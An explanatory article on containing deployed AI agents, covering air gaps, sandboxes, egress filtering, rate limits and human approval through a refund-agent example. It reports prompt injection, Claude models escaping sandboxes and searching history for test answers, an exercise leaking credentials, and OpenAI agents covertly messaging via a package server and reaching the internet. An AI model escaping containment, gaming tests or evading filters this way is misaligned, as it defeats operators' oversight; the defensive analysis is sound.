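# Containing AI systems at deployment: air gaps, capability limits, API scoping, rate limits and human approval

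## What containment means, and the parts of a deployed AI system

Containment is the practice of limiting what an AI system can reach, do or damage, whatever actions it attempts. It became an everyday engineering problem when companies began to use language models as agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or sending a message, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next action. An agent that goes wrong may delete a database or pay the wrong person, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. To limit such harm, an operator can cut the system's connections, make the system less capable, narrow the actions it may take, cap how fast it acts, or require a person's approval before it acts.

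Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of running an agent into the likelihood of a failure and its blast radius, which is the most damage the failure could do given what the system can reach. Containment limits the blast radius. The paper reports that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the blast radius keeps growing as agents get more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

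Alignment, by contrast, concerns what a system tries to do, and monitoring lets people see what it did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Alignment makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring detects them so that staff can respond, and security measures limit what a system can access or affect. Containment differs from monitoring largely in timing. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring of research models detects something worrying. If a critical boundary is at stake, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity. An agent can do a lot in that hour unless containment limits it.

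The meaning of "containment" varies a little. Anthropic uses the word only for access boundaries and treats human approval as a separate approach. The wider sense also includes approval, since an agent cannot complete an action that requires someone's consent on its own.

### Where the ideas come from

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. He wanted a method that would work on any program, however badly it behaved, even if confinement stopped the program from being useful. He treated confinement as a constraint that someone imposes on a program when it runs, not as a property of the program. This is also true of containing an AI model. Anthropic, for example, contains Claude differently in each of three products.

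Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, prevents leaks, but Lampson judged it impractical. Anything less leaves channels open, including legitimate ones. His example is the bill for the service, which the owner has to see and which can carry a coded message. A fixed format for bills cuts that leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Other channels are accidental, such as a program's effect on the speed of the whole machine. Where blocking these is too burdensome, he suggested putting a bound on how much information could pass. Lampson considered only leaks, but an agent can also do harm through its actions, such as emptying a bank account, without leaking any data.

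In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* put forward eight design principles, including least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. The paper's opening part gives the example of an airline reservation agent who can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to a manager. The chief benefit Saltzer and Schroeder claimed for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error.

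Another of the eight principles is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. An allowlist does this by permitting only listed destinations or actions. A mistake in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar thinking to advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he separated methods that limit what an AI can do from methods that shape its motives. Methods that limit an AI include "boxing", which minimises its interaction with the outside world, and "stunting", which limits its abilities or the information it gets. A boxed AI still needs some contact with the world to be useful, and it is hard to stunt an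 AI enough to make it safe while keeping it useful.

### The parts, followed through one email

Take an online shop, invented for illustration, that uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads 2,000 customer emails a day, looks up orders, issues about 150 refunds through a payments API and sends replies. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from another.)

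An incoming email goes first to the harness, the software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and enforces settings. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in open-source agents. The harness gathers the standing instructions, any stored memory, descriptions of the available tools and the new message, and sends them all to the model. The model returns text. If the text contains a request to use a tool, the harness picks out the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the messages and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the loop reaches a maximum number of steps.

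The model is a file of learned numbers called weights. An inference server loads the weights and computes the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some operators run a model on their own machines, but the shop rents access to one. Its harness sends each request over the internet to the developer's inference server, and the weights stay with the developer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. The shop's controls wouldn't restrict that copy either, because they apply only to the shop's own deployment.

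The tools are small programs that look up an order, issue a refund or send an email. To use them, the harness needs credentials, which are secret keys that other systems accept as proof of permission. The main concern is the payments credential. If it allows everything the shop's payments account allows, the agent's blast radius in money is whatever that account can pay out, even if the agent usually issues only 150 refunds a day. The network carries traffic between all these parts, and traffic that leaves an environment is called its egress. The users are the shop's staff, who set up the agent and give it instructions. Customers' emails are material for the agent to read, so customers are not users in this sense.

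The model produces only text. No money moves until the harness runs the refund tool and the payments company accepts the credential, and software can refuse the action at either point. The standing instructions may also include a line such as "never refund an order twice". Pirch and colleagues class this kind of written guidance as suggestion rather than enforcement, because it works only through the model, so text that the model reads later can override it.

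### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by source, and the scheme fits the shop well. One source is misuse by the user, whether malicious or careless. An employee might tell the agent to refund a friend's order, or to clear the backlog by Friday, forgetting that this means paying claims nobody has checked.

Another risk is model misbehaviour, where the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. It might issue the same refund twice because the first confirmation was slow to arrive. More capable models make fewer such mistakes, but in Anthropic's experience they are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal. Claude models have escaped a sandbox (a restricted environment that separates an agent's code from the host machine) to complete a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Long runs give a model more chances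 to do this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring it.

The remaining source is attack from outside. Part of this is ordinary hacking of the harness or the servers. Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which an AI reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. A customer might email a shop about a broken kettle and, further down, include an instruction to refund everything the customer has ever bought. The attack is possible because the standing instructions, the email and the results of tool calls all reach the model as one body of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts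 have authority. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. Vetting the tools does not solve the problem, because a sound mail program will still deliver a hostile email, and anyone who knows the shop's address can send one.

These sources of trouble can combine. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent, Claude Code, a prompt that looked like routine work but also told the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An outsider wrote the instructions, an innocent user delivered them, and the model received what looked like an ordinary request from that user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on egress and on which files the agent could read would have prevented the leak. Such limits do not depend on identifying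 the source of the trouble, because a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it.

### Boundaries in the environment and defences in the model

For every containment technique, it matters whether a control is enforced outside the model or relies on judgment. Software or hardware in the environment enforces some controls, so they hold whatever the model outputs. If the payments company rejects refunds above the original price, no wording in an email will change that. Safety training, standing instructions and classifiers rely on judgment, so they only change the probability of a bad action. Classifiers are models that label inputs, outputs or actions as acceptable or not, and they belong in this second group even when they run as separate programs, because their labels can be wrong.

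Defences of this second sort can be very good. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. If the single-attempt rate held for the shop, which is optimistic, and 20 of its 2,000 daily emails contained an injection, one would succeed about every 50 days. That may be tolerable if the worst it can do is refund one kettle, but not if the payments credential can empty the account.

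Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model as a completely untrusted component, much as an operating system treats its users, and ask that the security rules hold even when someone has manipulated the model. Microsoft reached a similar design in practice with its Azure SRE Agent. Jaloza (2026) explains in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials, which remain valid all the time, kept it autonomous at greater risk. The company responded by moving control out of the model and into the runtime around it.

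A boundary holds "whatever the model outputs" only if it is switched on and in the right place. GitLab, a software development platform, runs its agents' jobs in a sandbox, but if the sandbox cannot start, the job by default runs without it and logs a warning. Administrators can now change the setting so that the job fails instead. Placement matters because any agent that may issue refunds can refund the wrong person, and limiting its access alone cannot block undeserved refunds while allowing deserved ones. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) addresses a dispute over whether isolation is enough for the most capable systems.

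### What each technique bounds

| Technique | What it bounds | Definition | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Reach | The absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, direct or indirect, between a system and outside networks | Unworkable, since the agent has to reach the payments API |
| Sandbox | Reach | A restricted computing environment in which an agent's code runs apart from the host machine | Egress only to the model, the order database, the payments API and the mail server |
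| Capability limit | Ability | A restriction on what the AI system is able to do | A small model that is good at refund emails and poor at writing code |
| API scoping | Permission | Restricting which functions, data and parameters a credential lets its holder use through a software interface | A credential that can refund an existing order but cannot pay a new account |
| Rate limit | Quantity over time | A cap on how many requests, actions, tokens, bytes or how much money may pass in a given time | A daily ceiling a little above 150 refunds |
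| Human approval | Decision | A workflow, also called human-in-the-loop, in which a person must approve certain actions before they happen | An employee confirms each large refund |

Because these quantities differ, a tight limit on one does not reduce the others. An agent with a well-scoped credential but no rate limit could refund every order in the shop's records, because each refund is individually permitted. A rate limit would cap the total, but if the credential were badly scoped, the agent could still send the full daily allowance to a stranger.

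Air gaps, sandboxes, scoping and rate limits are environment boundaries. A capability limit usually changes the model itself, but it aims to remove an ability, whereas safety training mostly discourages the model from using one. Human approval is a hybrid, because the harness can make the agent wait without fail, but a person then makes the decision. That person's attention declines as more actions come up for approval, which is called approval fatigue. Human gates are an old idea in computing. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes "prescript", a rule to follow before gaining access, which leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

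### Two ambiguities

A developer can use API scoping and rate limits to restrict what customers may ask of its model, for instance by capping the tokens each customer can use per minute, while the shop can use them to restrict what its agent may do to other systems. People can easily confuse these two uses and think they are safer than they are. The developer's token cap may slow the refund agent down, but only a limit on the payments side restricts how much money the agent can refund, since a few dozen tokens are enough to request a refund of any size.

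The word "capability" has two meanings. In computer security it has meant an access right for half a century. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use some object. In AI it means an ability, such as writing code or finding security flaws. Anthropic uses it both ways in a single article, calling an entry on an allowlist a "capability grant" and elsewhere discussing "model capability". Bostrom's "capability control" covers both meanings, since it includes boxing, which restricts an AI's access to the world, and stunting, which reduces what the AI is able to do. "Permission" is a clearer word for an access right. If the shop withdraws the refund agent's payments credential, the agent loses a permission but keeps its capabilities.

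## Air-gapping: no connection at all

An air gap removes all of an agent's connections, so no traffic can enter or leave, whatever credentials the agent holds. Withdrawing the refund agent's payments credential, by contrast, would leave its other connections in place. Intelligence agencies, stock exchanges and nuclear plant operators isolated computers this way long before anyone considered isolating a language model.

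### The definition and its hard cases

The US Committee on National Security Systems (2015), which sets security standards for government systems that handle secrets, defines an air gap as a separation in which two systems have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand, under human control. The committee took its wording from Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), which gives the example of two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person who carries a disk from one to the other. The US standards agency NIST includes the committee's definition in its *Glossary*, which collects terms from many government documents, but warns readers not to treat the entries as official for any particular field. Some other bodies define the term differently.

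A reader could take the wording "not connected physically" to allow Wi-Fi. Members of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates agree on security rules, discussed this problem in 2022. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, proposed that crossing the gap should require physical manipulation that leaves tangible evidence, such as a cable where no cable should be. He worried that people would think they could remove wireless links through software settings. His test suits AI systems well, because an agent that controls a computer may be able to switch its Wi-Fi back on but cannot plug in a cable. The Forum's rules now require an air-gapped system to be physically and logically separated, disconnected and isolated from all other systems.

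Under the strict definition, an air-gapped system has no connection, not even a wireless or indirect one, and data moves in or out only when a person carries it.

| Case | Air gap? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A network behind a firewall | No | The cable is there, and software decides what passes along it |
| A laptop with Wi-Fi switched off in its settings | No | Software can switch it on again; taking out the radio would qualify |
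| A private cloud region | Usually not | "Private" normally means closed to outsiders, while the provider still manages the region over a network; a region with its own buildings, cables and staff, and no link out, qualifies |
| A one-way data link | No | Data crosses a physical link automatically, though in one direction only |
| A machine updated by USB drive | Yes | A person carries the data |
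| A sandbox whose only exit is a package server | No | The server supplies software components that it fetches from the internet, so the sandbox has an indirect path there |

The sandbox would be air-gapped if someone copied packages onto its package server by hand from a drive and the server had no other connection. The environment from which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had a network path out, so that incident is not evidence about air gaps.

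A one-way link, or data diode, does not count as an air gap but can be a better choice than one. A typical diode sends light down a fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. If it points inward, a model can receive a steady stream of documents but cannot reply through that link. A USB drive carried back and forth across an air gap moves data both ways, along with any malware that gets onto it.

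The definition describes a relation between two systems, so a machine can be air-gapped from one system and connected to another. A server on a classified network, for example, can be air-gapped from the internet while sharing its own network with thousands of other machines. The committee's glossary also lists devices that let a user reach data in several security domains from one place. A classified network joined to a less secret network through such a device would not be air-gapped from that network.

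A system with a high security rating is not necessarily air-gapped either. In June 2025 US agencies authorised the use of Claude at the highest levels of cloud certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such certifications concern how well a cloud is protected, and users normally reach that cloud over a network. Vendors also use the term "air gap" loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps and rates the last two as less secure. A logical gap usually uses software to separate systems on a shared network, which makes it closer to a firewall than to a physical gap.

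### Running a model behind the gap

A rented model like the shop's cannot be air-gapped, because it runs on the developer's servers. An air-gapped model needs its weights, inference server and harness inside the gap, along with any databases and tools it will use.

The weights go in first. The developer, or a cloud company working with it, copies them, encrypted, onto a storage device, and authorised staff carry the device to a transfer station. There they scan the files for malicious software and compute a checksum, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, which they compare with a value they received through a separate channel. Even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up only one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

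Operators have to carry in everything a connected system would download, including security patches, new versions of the model and new documents for it to read. Each delivery takes work, so they tend to bring updates in batches, and the software falls behind between deliveries. A flaw that a cloud provider might fix overnight for connected customers could stay open for weeks on a disconnected machine.

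Many outputs never leave as files, because someone inside reads the answer on a screen and acts on it. When a file must go out, a person reviews it and carries it across. Shirey notes that if the two sides hold information at different levels of secrecy, the move may also involve formally raising or lowering the data's classification. Governments generally let data move up to a more secret network with light checks and examine data coming down much more strictly. Light checks on incoming material are a weakness for a contained AI, because a document can carry a prompt injection across the gap as easily as an email can deliver one to the shop.

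### What the gap stops and what it lets through

Outsiders cannot steal the weights of an air-gapped model over a network or attack its harness or servers remotely. The model cannot send data out while it runs or act directly on outside systems such as a payments API. These protections hold even if the model misbehaves or a prompt injection succeeds, because the system has no network connection.

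An air-gapped agent can still do whatever its permissions allow inside the isolated system, including deleting a hospital's records if it has permission to. An employee can walk out with the terabyte drive. People outside also act on what the model produces, so an analyst who believes a wrong assessment can spread the error by repeating it, even if no file leaves the system.

The other way across an air gap is on media that people carry in, and the standard example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, designed it to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems reportedly had no internet connection. The worm got in through a failure to control removable media and other equipment that people brought into the plant, rather than through a network connection.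 Once inside, it needed no instructions from outside. It altered the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and outside analysts later estimated that the plant lost about 1,000 of them. Microsoft then patched the Windows flaws that the worm relied on, and Siemens, which made the control software, released a removal tool, but disconnected machines could get these fixes only if someone carried them in.

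Stuxnet followed a plan prepared by people who knew the plant. A capable model behind an air gap might be able to make its own plan, so cutting it off from outside controllers is less reassuring than it is with ordinary malware. Researchers have also shown that infected machines can signal across an air gap through channels such as sound, heat and radio emissions, though mostly slowly and over short distances.

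### Isolated models in government use

The best-documented deployments are in the US national security agencies. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that two Claude 3 models were available through Amazon's cloud marketplace for the US intelligence community and in AWS GovCloud. GovCloud, a separate region for government work, is not air-gapped, because customers can reach it over the internet. Anthropic later built models specifically for classified work. According to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, agencies at the highest level of national security already use these models, and only people who work in classified environments have access. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said the models can run in top-secret environments.

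In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks and at the National Laboratories. The uses he listed include intelligence analysis and simulation. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through platforms that Anthropic's partners run.

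A classified network restricts who may use it and what it may hold, but it may still connect to other networks, so some of these deployments may not meet the strict definition. Commercial products can meet it more clearly. Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a version of Google's cloud that offers its Gemini models, runs on hardware at the customer's own site without a connection to Google. A smaller organisation can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on a computer with no network hardware.

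### What the provider gives up

An air gap prevents a provider from doing what it can do with a rented model: look for misuse, refuse a request, limit how fast a customer can send requests, replace a faulty version or close an account.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described this loss in unusual detail in August 2026. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and binds users to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, a limited monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy, which is purely a contract, and cannot directly see how the department uses the model.

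The contract led to a public dispute. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the government to spying or sabotage. The government's risk assessment relied on the idea that Anthropic still had backdoor access to its models after delivering them.

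Anthropic denied having any such access, arguing in a court filing that April that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. By August nobody disputed the lack of access, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

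A month later a federal appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. He relied on Anthropic's acknowledgement that it builds restrictions into the model, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). At the May hearing he had raised the broader concern that the model "is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November 2026.

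The technical findings in the two rulings are consistent. Isolation removes the controls that a provider operates live, but anything the provider trained into the weights remains. A provider that wants a restriction to remain in force after delivery can build it into the model, which gives the customer a reason for suspicion, or put it in a contract, which the provider cannot enforce by technical means. The customer can test the model but cannot determine from the weights everything the model will refuse to do.

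Mistakes also take longer to fix. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve this. If the model had been behind an air gap, Anthropic would have learned of the refusals only if the agency reported them, and any change to the model would have had to arrive on a drive.

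Control over shutdown passes to the customer, who can stop or replace the model at any time. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, though retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. An air gap works well against model misbehavior and outside attacks, but it increases the risk of misuse by the customer because the provider can neither see nor stop it.

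### Can isolation hold a highly capable system?

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that any amount of isolation would contain an AI much more capable than the people guarding it. Their argument has three premises:

1. A useful system has to send something out.
2. A capable enough system can use any output to cause effects that its keepers did not intend.
3. The keepers cannot tell such outputs from harmless ones.

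If all three are true, the keepers can have a safe system or a useful one, but not both.

A useful system has to send something out. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered developing advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He pointed out that a perfectly sealed world would be pointless, since nobody outside could observe it or learn from it. Lampson had encountered the same problem with ordinary programs.

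The keepers can still decide how much comes out and in what form. If they ask *k* questions and allow *m* possible answers to each, the system can send at most *k* × log₂ *m* bits through its answers. A thousand yes-or-no answers come to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is about one short sentence of text and far too little to hold a copy of the model. (Capping the total traffic out of a connected system limits theft of the weights in the same way.) But even a single wrong answer could be disastrous, such as a "yes" when the keepers ask whether a reactor is safe to restart.

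The claim that a capable system can exploit any output rests mainly on how it might influence people. Chalmers thought that a system far more intelligent than its keepers could probably talk its way out if they let it talk to them. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied the "oracle", an AI that acts only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who question it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI in a handful of role-playing games and reported persuading some of the people playing its guards to let it out. These games are weak evidence because there were so few of them and he did not publish the conversations.

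Chalmers also suggested keeping information about our world from the system, so that it would have less to use if it tried to manipulate anyone. Developers of language models cannot easily do this, because they train the models on enormous amounts of human writing.

Even so, "any output" is too strong. If the keepers decide in advance how they will act on a "yes" and on a "no", the system can only choose between two actions they have already accepted. Persuasion needs more room than that, such as free text and a long conversation. Keepers can use fixed answer formats, wipe the system's memory between questions, and make sure that the people who talk to it have no power to release it. Some risk remains, because answers add up. A thousand yes-or-no answers about which suppliers to trust could push a company in a direction that no single answer would reveal.

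*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason why keepers cannot tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. Suppose a checker, Harm(*P*, *x*), always answered correctly whether running program *P* on input *x* would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, one could write a new program that first simulates *T* running on *I*, with no effect on the outside world, and then does something harmful if *T* finishes. This new program causes harm exactly when *T* finishes, so the checker would reveal, for every program and input, whether the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

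The proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, which is more than containment requires. Many particular programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints a single word and stops. Real computers also have limited memory, and their operators can stop a program after an hour. Running a program for a fixed number of steps shows whether it finishes within them, although working out what its actions would do to people is much harder. Most importantly, a checker can reject anything it cannot verify as safe. A checker that rejects everything never lets harm through, so the practical question is how many useful outputs a cautious one would allow. The same theorem applies to all software, including the programs banks run, and it does not imply that none of them can be run safely.

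Keepers also often check answers rather than programs, and an answer can be much easier to check than to produce. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them together to check them. A small, well-understood program can likewise verify each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Checking doesn't help much with a political forecast, whose errors may take years to appear, or with a large piece of software that contains one deliberate flaw.

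The argument therefore fails against a system that gives short, checkable answers to people who have decided beforehand how to use them. It is much stronger against one that produces long advice or complicated code faster than anyone can examine it. Organisations mostly want capable models for the second kind of work, such as intelligence analysis, one of the uses on Amodei's list.

### The refund agent behind a gap

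The refund agent would need a different design to work behind an air gap. The shop would buy a computer with no network hardware and install an open-weight model on it. Twice a day an employee would copy about 1,000 new emails and the latest order records onto a drive and carry it to the computer. The agent would read them and write a list of refunds, each with an order number, an amount and a reason chosen from a short menu. The employee would carry the list back, read it and issue the refunds. At a minute each, 150 refunds a day would take two and a half hours.

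A prompt injection in a customer's email could no longer cause a payment directly or send the order records to a stranger while the agent was running. It could still add an undeserved refund to the list. Because every line has the same few fields, a simple program on the connected side could reject any order number that does not exist and any amount above the price paid. Replies to customers are harder to check. If the agent writes them freely, its text reaches as many as 2,000 people a day, and one reply could contain another customer's address. If the agent could only choose from twenty standard replies, it could leak much less this way, but some customers would be puzzled by the answers they received.

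The gap would also introduce a risk of duplicate refunds. The agent sees the order records only as they stood at the last delivery, so it may list a refund that an employee already made by hand that morning. The program that checks the list would need to use live records to catch duplicates.

The shop would have to keep the drive free of malware and install its own updates, and no outside provider would notice if an employee began using the agent to refund friends. After a few weeks, the employee might also stop reading the list and upload the whole file to the payments company. The air gap would still meet the official definition because a person would be carrying the data, but an undeserved refund that passed the automatic checks would go out with the next batch.

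## Sandboxes and filtered network access

Most agents cannot do their work behind an air gap, so operators usually settle for a sandbox and a filter on its network traffic. The sandbox separates the agent's code from the machine it runs on, and the filter decides which outside systems the code can contact. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, calls the sandbox the south boundary, which protects the host machine, and the filter the north boundary, which keeps data from leaking out and protects everyone else from the agent. Either boundary can fail while the other holds. For example, a program can send a customer list to a stranger without leaving its sandbox.

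### How a sandbox separates code from the host

A program opens a file or a network connection by sending a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the confined program can still reach. This matters because a flaw in any reachable part may let the program escape.

The lightest mechanism runs the program as an ordinary process on the host and has the kernel refuse some of its requests. On Linux, Landlock limits the files and network ports a process may use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Apple's equivalent is Seatbelt. Anthropic uses this kind of sandbox for Claude Code on developers' machines, where the agent can read files but write only inside the project folder, and has no network access by default. The confined program still interacts directly with the host's kernel.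 *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox of this type that is not designed to defend against kernel flaws.

A container gives a program its own files, processes and network settings, but every container on a host shares that host's kernel. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel. The substitute runs as an ordinary program, handles most system calls itself, and passes only a limited set on to the host's kernel. Anthropic runs the code that its claude.ai chatbot writes in gVisor containers on its own servers, and each container's files last for one session.

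A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. To escape, the code inside has to defeat the hypervisor, which exposes much less to attack than a full host kernel. Cloud companies often use microVMs, virtual machines cut down to start quickly. Amazon, for example, runs customers' code on its Lambda and Fargate services in Firecracker microVMs.

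| Mechanism | What separates the code from the host | What the code can still attack | Approximate start-up time, from Wang and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Rules that the host's kernel applies to the process | The host's kernel | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (firejail or bubblewrap) |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network | The host's kernel | 300 ms (Docker without administrator rights) |
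| User-space kernel | A substitute kernel that handles most system calls | The substitute, then a small part of the host's kernel | 200 ms (gVisor) |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel on simulated hardware | The hypervisor | 100 ms (Firecracker) |

These times are rounded and come from the makers of one of the tools, so they are only a rough guide. The microVM provides stronger isolation than the container but starts in about a third of the time. Any of these delays would matter little for a refund agent that starts once each morning. A coding agent that runs 40 short commands a minute would spend 12 seconds of every minute waiting if each command started a new container, compared with about a quarter of a second with Sandlock.

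Some drawbacks appear only while the code is running. Wang and Zheng measured no slowdown in Redis, a widely used database, under Sandlock. They note that gVisor slows system calls and causes compatibility problems for some build tools. A virtual machine needs memory for its second kernel and can fail. Anthropic at first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork became unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept only the code execution inside.

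The order of strength in the table is approximate. Prasakis rates containers below microVMs but thinks containers are hard to compare with Seatbelt, because the answer depends on the type of attack. Many people use no isolation. Of 68 coding-agent users who answered his online survey, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox, and they complained about set-up and sharing files with the host. He recruited them mostly through his professional and university contacts and treats the result as anecdotal.

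### Filtering the traffic that leaves

A well-isolated program with an open internet connection can still leak everything it can read. Operators therefore start with default deny, which blocks every outgoing connection, then add an allowlist of destinations the work requires. How well this prevents leaks depends on how closely the filter examines the traffic.

A simple firewall checks the numeric address and port of each connection against its list. This test is coarse because many unrelated services can share one address. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent allowed to call an AI company's API may also be able to reach an attacker's service at the same address.

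A proxy, a server that receives the sandbox's requests and forwards only the acceptable ones, can be more selective. It can let the agent read a page but not upload a file, or use only one part of a website. However, most web traffic is encrypted, and the proxy can read it only if the sandbox trusts a certificate that the proxy controls. Sandlock leaves this inspection off unless the operator turns it on. A filter that checks only the destination lets through anything sent to a permitted domain, and Claude Cowork once leaked files through a domain it needed to function. Anthropic observed that its hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor had all been dependable, while the proxy it had written itself failed.

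Name lookups need their own control. Before a program connects to a website, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the name's numeric address. Whoever owns the name can change that address after the filter has approved it. Sandlock therefore looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and reuses that address from then on. The lookup is also a message that leaves the sandbox, even if the filter then refuses the connection. An operator can close this gap with a lookup server that answers only for names on the allowlist.

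A filter also needs a rule for cases it cannot decide. Sandlock refuses an operation when it cannot apply its policy reliably, and it will not start on Linux versions that lack the features it needs. By default, GitLab instead runs the job even if the sandbox fails to start.

### Transitive reach

An allowlist names the systems that a workload (any program or agent running in the sandbox) may contact directly. The workload can also reach whatever those systems can reach, and this wider set is its transitive reach. For example, if a workload may contact a package server and the server may contact the internet, the workload can reach the internet whenever it can get the server to pass something on.

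One way to find a sandbox's transitive reach is to draw every system as a dot, with an arrow to each system it can contact. The allowlist covers only the arrows that leave the sandbox, while transitive reach includes every dot the workload could get to by following arrows, in any number of steps. This is a worst case, because the workload can get past a service only if it can make that service contact the next one. Some services, such as mail servers, forward data by design. Others would do so only if they had a flaw, and an operator usually learns about the flaw after it has been exploited.

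Shared services also connect sandboxes to each other. Two agents with no direct link can still communicate if both can read from and write to the same server. If they log in with the same credential, the server cannot tell them apart, so operators cannot give one agent less access or cut off only the one that misbehaves.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's research environment had both weaknesses in the summer of 2026. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off its usual classifiers to measure their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal package server that was connected to the internet. Many separate runs used the same credential for that server. OpenAI described what happened next in a technical report in August.

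The first signs came during training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. The shared credential already let agents write to the server, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through the server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July were not aware of the message board or its significance.

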